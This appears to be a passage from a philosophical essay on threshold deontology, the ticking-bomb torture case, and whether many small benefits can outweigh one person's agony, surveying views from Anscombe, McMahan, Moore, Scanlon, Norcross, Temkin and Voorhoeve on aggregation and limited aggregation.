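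The quiet view seems less absurd when we think about people we love. A mother may hope that a stranger kills one person to save her five children and still think the killing would be wrong. Chappell allows for exceptions of this kind. It is harder to explain why people with nothing at stake should share her hope while the stranger is forbidden to act on it.

### The spectacle and the concert hall

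Double effect, Quinn's version of it and the means principle all forbid the spectacle in which the thousand enjoy watching one person suffer, even though its balance is +900. A larger audience would not make it permissible, except on views that let enough good override the constraint. The same goes for tormenting someone to frighten others into behaving well, or experimenting on people without their consent.

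The doctrine of double effect permits building the concert hall even though it will make one neighbour miserable, provided that the builders do what they reasonably can to limit the harm and the benefit is proportionate. Governments routinely rely on this kind of permission. Foot thought it acceptable to raise a country's level of education even if we can predict from statistics that more people will then kill themselves, because the policy's success does not depend on their deaths.

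Some people who object to using others would also object to the hall. Foot's rule against injuring one person to help others counts against it, as it does against the hospital gas. Kamm's principle would make the answer depend on whether the neighbour suffers from the pile drivers, which are a mere means, or from the noise of a thousand people enjoying themselves. Even double effect permits the hall only if its benefits are proportionate to the harm, and the doctrine has no rule for how many one-unit pleasures would make up for 100 units of misery.

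## Can enough good override the prohibition?

Most deontologists agree that you may not torture one person to spare five others the same treatment, but they disagree about whether you may do it to spare a thousand, or a million. Absolutists think the number makes no difference. Threshold deontologists think a person may break constraints once enough is at stake. Robert Nozick denied that we may sacrifice some people for others, but in a footnote to *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* he raised the possibility that people may break constraints to avoid "catastrophic moral horror", and said that he hoped largely to avoid the question.

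### Absolutists and their critics

In 1958 the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe wrote that anyone who thinks it an open question whether to arrange the execution of an innocent man "shows a corrupt mind", and that she did not want to argue with him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes such remarks to impatience. They are little help to someone who has to decide, because refusing to think about the question won't stop a bomb from going off. But Anscombe had good reason to be wary of exceptions. In *War and Murder*, she observed that war gives commanders and governments extraordinary opportunities for injustice, and that their own people tend to praise them for it at the time.

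The legal philosopher Matthew Kramer argues for a kind of absolutism. He thinks it is wrong to torture someone to placate people who demand it, even if those people would otherwise torture the victim more severely. He also distinguishes weakly absolute prohibitions, which apply in every possible situation, from strongly absolute ones, which also outweigh every duty that could conflict with them. Someone who breaks a weakly absolute prohibition to fulfil a weightier duty may have made the best choice available, but has still wronged the victim and owes them a remedy.

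Strong absolutism is hard to believe when the numbers are large. McMahan (2008), in *Torture in Principle and in Practice*, imagines bombers about to take off to destroy a city of 100,000 innocent people. You can stop them by blowing up their base, but one innocent person will die as a side effect. Few people except pacifists would forbid this. In a second case, you can save the city only by intentionally killing one innocent person. McMahan accepts that intentional killing is harder to justify, but he doubts that the agent's intention can matter enough to outweigh saving 100,000 lives.

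The legal philosopher Michael Moore gave threshold deontology its best-known defence. His *Torture and the Balance of Evils* (1989) examined whether an Israeli commission of inquiry was right to find the security service's methods of interrogating terrorist suspects largely defensible. According to Alexander's *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000), Moore holds that some acts are wrong despite a positive balance of good, but become permissible if the balance is large enough, especially when they avert something horrible rather than make comfortable people better off. The base case is therefore a poor candidate for Moore's exception, since its thousand small pleasures avert nothing horrible.

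Moore later compared a constraint to a dam. The water behind it can rise a long way without spilling over, until it reaches the top. He thought that almost no interrogator, and perhaps none, would ever face a choice in which the stakes were high enough to justify torturing an innocent person.

### The ticking bomb

The usual test case is a captive who can reveal where a bomb is hidden. The police have no time to search, and only torture will make the captive talk. If the bomb threatens a million people, many who detest torture will say that the police may use it.

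Levin argued in *Torture*, a 1982 magazine article, that anyone who allows torture in the extreme case has admitted that the decision is a matter of balancing lives against the means of saving them. They must then consider whether to torture to save 300 passengers from a bomb on a jumbo jet, then 100, then 10. But this doesn't follow. Someone who would break a solemn promise to save a life can still refuse to break it to save an hour, because she thinks the promise has some weight and a life has more.

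The standard story is also a bad test of thresholds because its captive is guilty. McMahan points out that a terrorist who has planted a bomb is responsible for making it inevitable that someone will suffer. Like an attacker whose victim fights back, he is liable to necessary and proportionate harm, so torturing him would not wrong him. Testing whether numbers alone can override a constraint requires an innocent captive, and McMahan suggests the terrorist's small child. If the terrorist would give in sooner on seeing his child tortured, simply choosing the lesser evil might even require the police to torture the child instead of him. McMahan finds that clearly wrong, yet he thinks most people would allow it if it offered the best chance of saving a city with more than a million children. People who make both judgements already accept that the constraint has a threshold.

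### A difference or a ratio

A threshold deontologist has to say what the numbers are supposed to reach. Suppose that killing *h* innocent people would save *s* others. One rule permits the killing when the difference, *s* − *h*, is at least some number *D*. Another permits it when the ratio, *s*/*h*, is at least some number *R*. Killing 1 to save 10 and killing 100 to save 1,000 have the same ratio, 10, but the differences are 9 and 900. If we set *D* at 500 and *R* at 50, the two rules give these verdicts:

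| Killed | Saved | Difference | Ratio | Difference rule | Ratio rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 10 | forbids | forbids |
| 100 | 1,000 | 900 | 10 | permits | forbids |
| 1 | 100 | 99 | 100 | forbids | permits |
| 10,000 | 10,600 | 600 | 1.06 | permits | forbids |

The last row is awkward for the difference rule. When thousands of lives are at stake, the rule permits killing almost as many people as the killing saves, which few deontologists would accept. Its verdict also depends on how we group choices. If a hundred people each have to decide whether to kill 1 to save 10, the rule forbids each of them to do it, but it would permit one person who faced all hundred choices together to kill all hundred victims. The ratio rule gives the same answer in both cases, and in experiments people mostly seem to judge by the ratio.

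But a strict ratio becomes unbelievable at the largest scale. If *R* were 1,000, nobody could kill 10 million people to save others, because that would require saving 10 billion, which is more people than there are. The rule would forbid it even if the alternative were the death of everyone on Earth. A threshold deontologist could let the required ratio fall as the numbers grow, but would then have to explain the ratio at every scale instead of a single number.

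### Why that number?

The philosopher Anthony Ellis (1992) argued that any threshold at which murder becomes right would be arbitrary. *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology* (Cook, 2017) discusses his example, in which hijackers will blow up a plane carrying 400 people unless we murder somebody. Murdering one person to save one is wrong, and threshold deontologists say that murdering one to save 400 is right, so it must become right somewhere in between. Ellis argued that they have no basis for choosing that point, because they think murder is wrong in itself, whatever it brings about, while saving lives matters because of its outcome, and no common scale measures the two.

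One answer is that the threshold is vague, like the number of grains that make a heap. In Cook's version, the threshold is a range. For example, the murder is wrong if it saves fewer than 50 lives, optional if it saves between 50 and 100, and required if it saves more than 100. This fits the way many people feel certain at both ends and unsure in the middle.

Cook realizes that both edges of the range need explaining. He places them where people's considered judgements, on average, start and stop wavering, and he allows that different cultures may have different thresholds. This is much less convincing. A survey can show where people hesitate, but not whether they are right to. Cook also sets aside the judgements of absolutists and act consequentialists as contrary to common sense, so his survey could not count as evidence that there is a threshold at all. Ellis had already replied that if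 everyone agreed on 50 and nobody could give a reason, this would be a bizarre mystery from which we would learn nothing about morality.

A better defence is that his critics need unexplained numbers too. Absolutists about torture must say how much pain counts as torture. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on torture describes that threshold as disputed. McMahan asks absolutists why pain just above the threshold can never be justified when pain just below it can. Utilitarians need an exchange rate between agony and mild pleasure, and nobody has derived one from anything more basic.

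Judith Jarvis Thomson and Samantha Brennan make thresholds look less arbitrary by tying them to what the victim stands to lose. Much less has to be at stake to justify punching someone on the nose than to justify killing them. On this view, constraints differ in strength, and there is no special number at which morality changes.

Brennan added two conditions. Each beneficiary must have a certain minimum at stake to count, and at least one must have as much at stake as the victim. The base case fails the second condition, since nobody gains more than one unit and the sufferer loses 100. But Cook shows that the conditions have a strange result. If a million people will each lose a thumb unless we cut off one person's arm, Brennan's second condition forbids cutting it off. If one more person will lose an arm unless we do so, the condition is met and the million thumbs now count, although nothing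 about the thumbs has changed.

### One more hostage

Alexander thought that thresholds would lead to absurd results in practice. He assumed, for the sake of argument, that officers may torture an innocent person to save 100 lives but no fewer, and imagined a terrorist who will give in if the police torture his innocent mother.

In one of his cases, the terrorist holds only 99 hostages. The police trick a man in a wheelchair into coming so close to the bomb that it would kill him. That puts 100 people in danger, so the police torture the mother, the terrorist talks, and everyone survives. The man was already at some risk of injury from the explosion, so he may even be better off. In another case there are 100 hostages, and after some torture the terrorist reveals where one of them is. Only 99 remain in danger, so it seems that the police must stop, having tortured a woman to save one person.

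Cook answers that luring the man was wrong because the police used him as a means to make the torture permissible, and the 100 lives were barely enough to justify the torture alone. This addresses the luring, but the man could have wandered into the building by accident. Whether the police may torture the mother would then depend on whether he happened to enter.

In the second case, Cook thinks the police should continue, because the whole course of torture is justified by the fact that it will save all 100 hostages. If the terrorist stops talking after revealing fifty locations, Cook concludes that the torture was never permissible. But the police could not have known this when they began. It is also hard to see why they may go on torturing the mother to save the last hostage when they would not have been allowed to start torturing her to save 99.

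A threshold deontologist can make the sudden change less alarming by arguing that it is small. If the constraint against torturing the mother weighs as much as 100 lives, then torturing her to save 99 is narrowly unjustified, and torturing her to save 101 is narrowly justified. She suffers a serious wrong in both cases, and the two extra lives settle a choice that was already very close. This seems the best reply to Alexander, but it requires weighing the constraint against the lives saved, as a consequentialist would.

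### Is it still deontology?

The suspicion has some mathematical support. The ratio rule permits killing when *s*/*h* ≥ *R*, which is the same as

*s* − *R* × *h* ≥ 0.

An agent who counted every death she caused as *R* deaths, and then chose the best total, would never break this rule. The economist Amartya Sen described a form of consequentialism that weights outcomes by the agent's own part in them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a threshold that varies with the seriousness of the wrong may be equivalent to this form of consequentialism.

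Even so, an ordinary consequentialist ranks outcomes in the same way whoever is choosing. If *R* is 50, I must count a murder I commit to prevent five others as fifty deaths, while each of the five murderers must count his own murder as fifty deaths and mine as one. We therefore can't all choose by the same ranking. So the theory keeps the feature that made deontology seem paradoxical, although the prohibition now has an upper limit.

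Alexander also objected that thresholds are foreign to deontology and serve only to rescue it from counterexamples. On a threshold view, he argued, people are not resources for others until the threshold is reached, and then they suddenly are. Moore (2018), in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, replied that the most stringent obligation prevails on both sides of the threshold. Cook replied that breaking a constraint remains wrong in one respect even when it is right overall. This brings him close to Kramer's weak absolutism, so absolutists and their opponents disagree partly about what to call an act that is justified but still wrongs someone.

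*How Deontologists Can Be Moderate (and Why They Should Be)* (Johnson, 2019) compares two cases to show the wrong that remains. Claudia, a rich entrepreneur, saves 10,000 people by giving a million dollars to charity. Janik saves 10,001 people from a bomb by killing an innocent bystander, because somebody has hidden the detonator inside the bystander's body. Both save 10,000 on balance. If Claudia is delighted, we admire her, but if Janik is delighted, something is wrong with him. He should feel what Stephen de Wijze calls tragic remorse, a mixture of guilt and anguish at having done something terrible that he had to do. Johnson thinks this is how Janik continues to respect the person he killed. The bystander might reasonably think this shows little respect, and a utilitarian such as Smart could want Janik to feel remorse too.

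Johnson argues that there must be some threshold because respecting people means taking them into account in our decisions as well as not harming them. If no number of deaths could change Janik's mind about killing, she thinks, it is insincere to say that he took those people into account. An absolutist can answer that their lives would change his mind about nearly everything else, since he would give up his savings, break his promises or die to rescue them. Johnson needs the further claim that their lives must be able to change his mind about killing too, which is the point in dispute.

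### Permission without a duty

Passing the threshold may make an act permissible without making it a duty. Philosophers call this kind of permission a lesser-evil option. In the trolley case, for example, Thomson at first thought the bystander may throw the switch but need not.

The sacrifice required of the agent can't fully explain why turning the trolley would be optional, since a bystander can throw the switch while giving up almost nothing. Thomson's explanation is more promising: turning the trolley wrongs the man on the side track even if it is permissible. It might be morally up to each of us whether to wrong one person for the sake of others.

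Lesser-evil options can have odd results. Suppose a trolley is heading toward five people, with one person on a side track to the left and two on a side track to the right. A bystander may do nothing and let the five die, or turn the trolley left and kill the one. She may not turn it right and kill the two, although that would be better than letting the five die. Deontologists can explain this by saying that the two could complain that she could have saved the five by killing only one person. A consequentialist will still find it strange to forbid the second-best outcome and permit the worst.

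It is also hard to believe that the option remains however much good is at stake. Johnson thinks Janik has a duty to kill the bystander, and on Cook's account the option ends at the top of the range. In *War and Massacre* (1972), Nagel was less confident that such cases have a good answer. He thought a person who feels the force of both kinds of reason may find every course of action unacceptable, including doing nothing.

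### When nobody is certain

All of these rules assume that the agent knows what will happen. The obvious way to handle uncertainty is to multiply lives by probabilities. Suppose the threshold is 500 lives and a suspected bomb threatens 1,000. Torture will save them only if there is a bomb, the captive knows where it is, the captive tells the truth, and the police arrive in time. If each of these has a 70 percent chance, given the ones before it, the chance of success is 0.7⁴, or about 24 percent. The expected number of people saved is then about 240, too few to justify the torture.

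Barrington (2022) explains in *Deontological decision theory* that uncertainty is a greater problem for absolutists. If killing an innocent person is infinitely bad, then any act with the slightest chance of killing one is also infinitely bad, and driving to work is as bad as murder. If avoiding such killings instead takes priority over everything else, we must always choose the act with the smallest risk of one, and could hardly do anything.

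Absolutists could ignore risks below some cutoff, such as 0.3 percent, but Barrington shows that this makes their verdicts depend on irrelevant details. Boris and Doris each want to test a missile that has a 0.4 percent chance of going astray. If Boris's goes astray, it will hit a building with 100 civilians. That risk is above the cutoff, so he may not fire. If Doris's goes astray, it will hit either a building with 99 civilians or one with 101, with a 0.2 percent chance of each. Both risks are below the cutoff, so she may fire. Barrington proposes instead that absolutists first rule out any act whose overall expected breach of duty is too great, and then choose the best of the rest. This treats Boris and Doris alike. But absolutists would still have to say how much risk is too great, and that number is no easier to justify than a threshold deontologist's threshold.

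High thresholds also cause problems when people are unsure whether a constraint applies. In *Another thought on consequentializing*, Pruss (2022) supposes that breaking a constraint is so bad that saving a million lives would not justify it. Now suppose you can save 10,000 people by an act that you are 99 percent sure violates no constraint. Weighted by its probability, the remaining 1 percent chance of a violation counts against the act at least as heavily as 10,000 deaths, so it seems you should let the 10,000 die. Pruss finds this very implausible. A threshold deontologist can avoid it by choosing a lower threshold, or by denying that moral uncertainty should be treated like uncertainty about facts.

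David Luban, in *Liberalism, Torture, and the Ticking Bomb* (2005), and Henry Shue, in *Torture in Dreamland* (2006), object that the ticking bomb example assumes a certainty that no interrogator has. Luban points out that real interrogators hold someone who might know something about a plot that might exist. Shue adds that the example treats torture as a rare, isolated act, whereas a government that wants effective torturers must train them and keep them employed.

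Threshold deontologists can accept all of this, as McMahan does, because it concerns whether real cases ever reach the threshold, not whether a threshold exists. He thinks torture can be justified in principle, but he knows of no actual case where the stakes were high enough to justify torturing an innocent person, and he wants the law to ban torture without exceptions. He also warns that a vague threshold gives little protection, because people who want to torture can always say that the evil they hope to prevent is great enough.

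The case of Maher Arar, a Syrian-born Canadian engineer, shows how little evidence people can act on. According to Bellamy in *No pain, no gain?*, American officials detained him in New York in September 2002 because someone had photographed him drinking coffee with a suspected terrorist. They sent him to Syria, where he was tortured for twelve months. Nobody could have estimated from that photograph how many lives, if any, his torture might save.

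## Can many small benefits outweigh one person's agony?

When threshold deontologists allow someone to kill one person to save a million, each of the million has as much at stake as the victim. In the base case, by contrast, nobody gains more than one unit and the sufferer loses 100. Someone who would break a constraint to save a city can consistently refuse to break it for any number of small pleasures, and may even deny that such pleasures could ever add up to a better outcome.

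### The transmitter room and the dust specks

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon imagined an accident at a television station during a World Cup match. Equipment in the transmitter room has fallen on a man called Jones, crushing his hand and giving him extremely painful electric shocks. The station can free him only by turning off the transmitter for fifteen minutes. The match will last another hour, and his injury will not get worse in that time. Scanlon thought the station should rescue him at once, whether a million people are watching or a hundred million.

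Anyone who adds up the losses will disagree. Suppose that missing a minute of the match is one ten-thousandth as bad as a minute of the shocks. Rescuing Jones now would make each viewer miss 15 minutes of the match, and waiting would give Jones 60 minutes of shocks. The losses are equal at 40,000 viewers. With a hundred million viewers, their total loss is 2,500 times his.

Scanlon's verdict comes from contractualism, his general theory that an act is wrong if every principle permitting it could reasonably be rejected by someone. Only the objections of individual people count. Jones can object to an hour of agony, while the strongest objection on the other side is to missing fifteen minutes of football. A hundred million people can make that objection, but their number doesn't make any one person's objection stronger.

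In 2007 Yudkowsky asked his readers to choose between torturing one person for 50 years and putting a barely noticeable speck of dust in the eye of each of 3^^^3 people. That number is a tower of about 7.6 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below. He ruled out side effects such as car crashes. Most people chose the specks, but Yudkowsky chose the torture, because he thought anything bad at all, multiplied by such a number, must be worse than anything that can happen to one person.

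### Do the numbers count at all?

The most radical way to protect Jones is to deny that numbers matter even when everyone has the same amount at stake. In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), the American philosopher John Taurek discussed a version of Foot's scarce-drug case and rejected her verdict that the doctor should save the five. He said that if all six patients were strangers to him, he would toss a coin to give each an even chance. He reasoned that if the five died, no one would suffer a loss greater than that of a single life.

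Patrick Wu's draft *Foundations for Non-Aggregative Ethics* builds on an analogy from another of Taurek's papers. Two people's weights add up, but their sprinting abilities do not add up to anything we could compare with Usain Bolt's. Similarly, no number of mildly curious people adds up to one intensely curious child. Wu thinks that, like curiosity, the importance of what happens to a person depends on that person's point of view, so we have reason to doubt that such importance adds up across people.

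This is hard to reconcile with the fact that an earthquake that kills a thousand people seems to most of us far worse than one that kills a single person. Wu admits that this reaction supports adding up harms across people, but he argues that numbers can matter without adding. If more children would use one park than another, we should build the playground in the first, even if their enjoyment can't be added up. One method is to match each child on one side with a child on the other and choose the side with children left over. This is a reply to Taurek's proposal to flip a coin, but the method works only when the people on both sides have similar amounts at stake.

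### From agony to trifles

The best argument against protecting Jones starts with one person in agony and changes the case in small steps. If the agony has an intensity of 100, the first step replaces that person with 1,000 people who each suffer pain of intensity 90 for just as long. Most people would say this is worse, because the pain is only slightly milder and a thousand times as many people feel it. The next step replaces each of them with 1,000 people whose pain is a tenth milder again, and so on.

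| Step | Pain of each person | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 |
| 1 | 90 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 81 | 1 million |
| 3 | 73 | 1 billion |
| 4 | 66 | 1 trillion |
| 44 | about 1 | 10¹³² |

After 44 steps, each person feels something like a dust speck. If every step made things worse, then the specks are worse than the agony. If each step only doubled the number of people, the 44 steps would end with about 17.6 trillion people, each with a pain of about 1, so the argument does not depend on there being more people than atoms in the universe.

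The argument relies on transitivity, which means that if one outcome is worse than a second, and the second is worse than a third, the first is worse than the third. At least one of these claims must therefore be false: each step makes things worse, "worse than" is transitive, and no number of trifles is worse than one agony.

Someone who rejects the claim about the steps has to find a step that does not make things worse. To reject step 11, for example, they would have to believe that a single pain of 35 is worse than any number of pains of 31. In *Comparing Harms* (1997), the philosopher Alastair Norcross presented a sequence that runs from one death through mutilations, broken ankles and sprained ankles to mild headaches. The most likely place for a break is the first step, from death to mutilation, since death takes away everything a person has. But Norcross doubted that anyone who seriously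 considered it would believe that one death is worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe.

In *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) makes a break harder to defend by varying how long the pain lasts. Suppose that ten minutes of pain at 35 were worse than any number of ten-minute pains at 31. We could replace the ten minutes with a huge number of pains at 35 that each last a second less, and repeat this until each lasts only one second. Then we could replace each one-second pain with ten minutes at 31 for many people. Anyone who denies that every step makes things worse has to say that one second at 35 for one person is worse than ten minutes at 31 for any number of people, or that making a pain one second shorter matters more than inflicting it on 100,000 times as many people. Some philosophers think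 that no amount of lesser things can outweigh suffering beyond a certain depth, but they have to place that depth somewhere on such a scale.

### Accepting the conclusion

Norcross accepts that a large enough number of headaches is worse than one death. He argues that the rest of us already act as though we agree. When a government raises a speed limit, for example, it makes travel more convenient for many people and causes a few deaths. Most people think at least some such increases are for the better.

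Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, gives a more exact version of the argument:

1. It is better that one person dies than that five million people each run a one-in-a-million risk of dying, because the risk can be expected to kill five.
2. It is better that five million people each run that risk than that they all have a moderate headache for a day. Most of us would drive to a pharmacy to get rid of such a headache.
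3. By transitivity, it is better that one person dies than that five million people have headaches.

Each person in the second step accepts a risk for their own relief, and so is compensated in a way that the sufferer in the base case is not. A critic can therefore accept the second step and reject the first. Before anything happens, each of the five million can object only to a tiny risk, while the one who dies can object to certain death. But the critic then has to prefer an option that will probably kill about five people over one that kills a single person, only because nobody yet knows who the five are.

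Yudkowsky makes a related point in *The "Intuitions" Behind "Utilitarianism"*. People who insist that no amount of money is worth a life will drive an extra mile to save $10. He argues that if lives always came first, money and comfort would never affect a decision, because some tiny difference in the risk of death would always settle it. He credits the computer scientist Peter Norvig with the same observation about Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, whose first law forbids them to harm humans. If that law had strict priority, the other laws would never influence the robots' actions. This is a good argument against giving lives absolute priority at every level of risk, but it does not refute someone who gives them priority only when the risk to somebody is substantial.

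Michael Huemer's version of the argument, as Bentham's Bulldog retells it, involves an enormous number, *N*, of distant planets. On each planet, somebody can either prevent eight billion people from stubbing their toes or take a 1/*N* chance of preventing one torture. It seems clear that they should prevent the stubbed toes, since 1/*N* is practically zero and what happens on other planets should make no difference. If preventing the stubbed toes is better on every planet, it is presumably better everywhere at once. Taking the chance on every planet would prevent one torture on average, with about a 63 percent chance of preventing at least one. So preventing 8 billion × *N* stubbed toes would be better than preventing, on average, one torture.

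Defenders of the conclusion also distrust the intuition against it. In one study, people would pay about as much to save 2,000 birds as 200,000. In another, which Yudkowsky mentions, they would pay only 28 percent more to protect 57 wilderness areas than to protect one. Defenders argue that if we cannot feel the difference between 2,000 and 200,000, our feelings are a poor guide to 3^^^3 dust specks.

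That is a strong reason to ignore any immediate reaction to 3^^^3. In her doctoral thesis, *The Relevance View*, Mann (2026) defends the opposite intuition against this objection, and the transmitter room example helps her case. On the figures above, Jones's agony was already outweighed at 40,000 viewers, about the capacity of a football stadium. People can picture a full stadium quite well and still think the station should rescue him.

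### Giving up transitivity

The American philosophers Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels kept the judgements about the steps and the two ends, and gave up transitivity. They argue that different things matter in different comparisons. When two pains are almost equally intense, the number of people determines which outcome is worse, but when one is agony and the other a trifle, the answer depends on the difference in intensity. "Taller than" is transitive because each person has one height, which we use in every comparison. If the badness of an outcome depends on what we compare it with, it has no single value of this kind, and we have no reason to expect "worse than" to be transitive too.

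Warren Quinn's self-torturer makes a series of choices that each look sensible but together leave him in agony. He wears a device that sends electric current through his body at settings from 0 to 1,000. He is offered $10,000 each time he moves up one setting, an increase too small for him to feel, and he always accepts. At 1,000 he has $10 million and is in such pain that he would give it all back to return to 0. Quinn concluded that the man's preferences were intransitive. Norcross rejected the further claim that the man is really better off after each step. The man is not screaming at 0 but is at 1,000, so some of the increases must make an objective difference, even if he cannot notice it. This answer does not work against Rachels and Temkin, because the steps in their arguments are large enough to notice.

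Without transitivity, every option in a choice can be wrong. In one of Norcross's examples, a consequentialist is driving a runaway trolley with three cars towards a fork with three tracks. If he does nothing, one car will go down each track, killing one person, breaking a million people's legs and giving ten billion people mild headaches. He has three buttons, each of which sends all the cars down one track, so that only one of these harms occurs. If one death is better than the broken legs, the broken legs are better than the headaches, and the headaches are better than the death, then whichever button he presses, another would have been better, so nothing he can do is permissible. A consequentialist who believed in genuine moral dilemmas could welcome this result, but Norcross noted that few consequentialists believe in them. He kept transitivity because he thought it far more firmly established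 than the belief that no number of headaches is worse than a death, which speed limits already put in doubt.

Intransitive preferences can also cost money. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a penny for each swap, and after three swaps she will have what she started with and three cents less. She can refuse the last trade, but then her choice between two things depends on how she got one of them.

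Giving up transitivity does not remove the sharp line either. Suppose we compare each step directly with the original agony. The thousand pains of 90 are worse than the agony, but the specks are not. Somewhere between them, there must be two neighbouring levels of pain such that enough pain at the higher level can outweigh the agony, but no amount at the lower level can. This boundary must exist even if it is vague. Theron Pummer raised this problem, which applies to anyone who treats the two ends of the sequence differently.

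### Limited aggregation

Many deontologists want to add claims together in some cases but not in others. Kamm was an early defender of this position, and Alex Voorhoeve gave it its most influential formulation in 2014, under the name Aggregate Relevant Claims. It has three parts:

1. A person has a claim to an option if it would make them better off than the alternative would. The claim is stronger the more they stand to lose.
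2. The relevant claims are exactly those that are strong enough in comparison with the strongest claim on the other side.
3. We should choose the option that satisfies the greatest sum of relevant claims, each weighted by its strength.

Suppose a claim is relevant when it is at least a fifth as strong as the strongest claim on the other side. If one person will suffer 100 units of pain unless we help, and other people will each suffer 20, then six of them outweigh the one, since 6 × 20 = 120. If the others will each suffer 1 unit, their claims are irrelevant, no matter how many people there are. On this view, we should help Jones in the transmitter room however large the audience is.

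Steuwer's *Aggregation, Balancing, and Respect for the Claims of Individuals* bases the justification on Voorhoeve's argument about how far people may favour themselves. Most of us think a person may save her own legs rather than a stranger's life. If so, her claim to keep her legs competes with his claim to live, even when a third party chooses between them. But nobody may let a stranger die to avoid a headache. Someone who gets a headache because we saved a life therefore cannot complain, since she would have had to save that life too if the choice had been hers.

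Defenders of limited aggregation usually present it as a view about what we ought to do, not about which outcome is better. In *Lives, Limbs, and Liver Spots*, Liao and Lim (2024) argue that we should save a young woman from death rather than prevent any number of people from having liver spots, but they make explicit that they are not claiming her survival is the better outcome. On this view, someone can accept the spectrum argument's ranking of outcomes and still hold that we should rescue Jones.

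Wu thinks this middle position is unstable. Suppose a googol of people (10¹⁰⁰) have to wait a few minutes for a broadcast because a stage manager was chatting and forgot to call the conductor. No strong claim competes with theirs, so their claims stay relevant. If the delay is still unimportant, small losses never add up to anything important. If it is a catastrophe, our feelings about vast numbers of small losses, which were the evidence for limited aggregation, are badly wrong. A limited aggregationist could reply that the delay really is a catastrophe, and that she rescues the stagehand who collapses before the show because of what she owes him, not because a googol of delays is trivial. This seems consistent, but it makes her refusal to count the delays much harder to accept.

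She could say instead that trifles add up only to a limit, so that preventing any number of headaches is worth less than saving a life. But Steuwer points out that if the same limit applies to serious harms, then once we are saving some large number *n* of people from severe disability, we have almost no reason to save one more. We would then have to save *n* people from disability and one from a headache rather than *n* + 1 from disability.

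### Adding people to both sides

Because a claim's relevance depends on which other claims it competes with, adding or removing people can have strange effects. Norcross noticed one in a choice between saving one person's life, saving 1,000 people from severe impairment, and saving a million people from mild impairment. Suppose that mild impairment is relevant to severe impairment but not to death, and that you set off to save the thousand. On the way, a boulder blocks the road to the dying person, whom you were not going to save anyway. The mild impairments are now relevant, so you have to turn round and save the million.

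Patrick Tomlin found a similar problem with two options. One is to save a dying person, and the other is to save ten people from severe impairment. The ten narrowly win. Then ten people facing mild impairment join each group. The claims of those who join the dying person count, because they compete with severe impairments, but the claims of those who join the ten do not, because they compete with a death. The dying person's group can now win, although both groups gained the same claims.

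Joe Horton argued in 2018 that limited aggregationists face a fatal dilemma. Hart's *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* illustrates this dilemma with an example about hospital wards. Hart assumes that one death balances four lost limbs, that one case of paraplegia balances four lost fingers, and that lost fingers are irrelevant when weighed against a death.

At first, Ward A contains one dying person and Ward B contains 1,000 people who will each lose a finger. The hospital should help Ward A. Then 100 people threatened with paraplegia arrive in Ward A, and five threatened with losing a limb arrive in Ward B. If the hospital compares the strongest claims first, the five limbs outweigh the death, and the 1,000 fingers then outweigh the 100 cases of paraplegia. The hospital should now help Ward B instead, even though Ward A gained more people, who face worse injuries.

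A limited aggregationist who avoids this result runs into the other half of the dilemma, because she has to reverse her verdicts when she combines groups:

| Choice | Whom to help |
|---|---|
| 1 death or 5 limbs | the limbs |
| 100 cases of paraplegia or 1,000 fingers | the fingers |
| 1 death and 100 cases of paraplegia, or 5 limbs and 1,000 fingers | the death and paraplegia |

The limbs outweigh the death and the fingers outweigh the paraplegia, but if we pair the same groups differently, the death outweighs the fingers and the paraplegia outweighs the limbs. Any verdict on the combined groups will therefore contradict the results of one pairing. Hart shows that no limited aggregationist can escape this problem.

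Hart thinks we can avoid the first half of the dilemma, which would be devastating, but must accept the second half, which is harmless. He proposes matching each claim with the closest relevant claim on the other side. In the combined case, the paraplegia claims cancel the limb claims, which are closer to them than to the death claim. Nothing left can outweigh the death claim, which makes the finger claims irrelevant. Hart compares this to football, in which a team can lose although each of its players is better than the opposing player in the same position. A claim's weight depends on which other claims are present, as a player's value depends on the rest of the team.

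The comparison explains how reversals are possible, but it does not justify all of them. Horton imagined a person with two pairs of buttons. If she has to press one button after the other, she saves the limbs and then the fingers. If her arms are long enough to press two buttons at once, she should prevent the death and the paraplegia instead. Hart answers that arm length is irrelevant. The person should treat the choices separately if she can combine the groups in any way she likes, and as one choice if saving the limbs would force her to save the fingers too.

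When all four combinations are available, she therefore saves the limbs and the fingers. But suppose we remove two combinations she would not have chosen, which are preventing the death and saving the fingers, and saving the limbs and preventing the paraplegia. She then has to prevent the death and the paraplegia instead. This is the same kind of problem as Norcross's boulder. Hart's answer to the dilemma therefore works only for people who can accept that her choice depends on options she would not choose.

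Mann's thesis develops versions of the view for choices with more than two options. She argues that these require a "binary contrastive" account of moral reasons, on which a claim gives a reason to choose one option rather than another particular option, not a reason to choose it in general. This makes it less surprising that a reason disappears when the alternative does. It will not reassure readers who think that if the road to someone you were never going to help is blocked, that should not affect what you ought to do.

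### In the fog

Uncertainty raises a further difficulty. In *A new puzzle for limited aggregation*, Kowalczyk (2024) imagines a ship's captain with a supply of medicine and three islands. Without the medicine, the one inhabitant of island A will die, 1,000 people on B will each lose an arm, and a million people on C will each lose a finger. Comparing two islands at a time, the captain judges that the medicine should go to B rather than A, to C rather than B, and to A rather than C, since losing a finger is irrelevant when a life is at stake.

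In thick fog, the ship is equally likely to be in any of three positions: close to A with B further off, close to B with C further off, or close to C with A further off. The third island is always out of reach. Those on the further island would have to wait, which is stressful. In each position, the captain would judge it best to head for the further island, so he can decide to do that without knowing where he is.

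But every islander would rather he went to the closer island. Each group has a one-in-three chance of rescue whichever rule he follows. If he always goes to the further island, the rescued people also have to wait, so he has made everyone's prospects worse. Someone who simply adds up the harms avoids this, because she goes to C whenever she can reach it.

An older puzzle of this kind relied on people being willing to take risks. A cruise ship has sunk, leaving one passenger on a desert island where he will die of thirst and the rest on another island where they will only have migraines. Nobody knows who is where. Rescuing the one gives each of *n* passengers a 1/*n* chance of being the person saved. If *n* is large, they would presumably prefer the captain to spare the others their migraines instead, just as people might agree beforehand to a gamble in which one of them loses badly. A passenger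 who refused all risk could object to this choice. Nobody can make that objection in the fog case, because the further island offers the same chances of a worse result.

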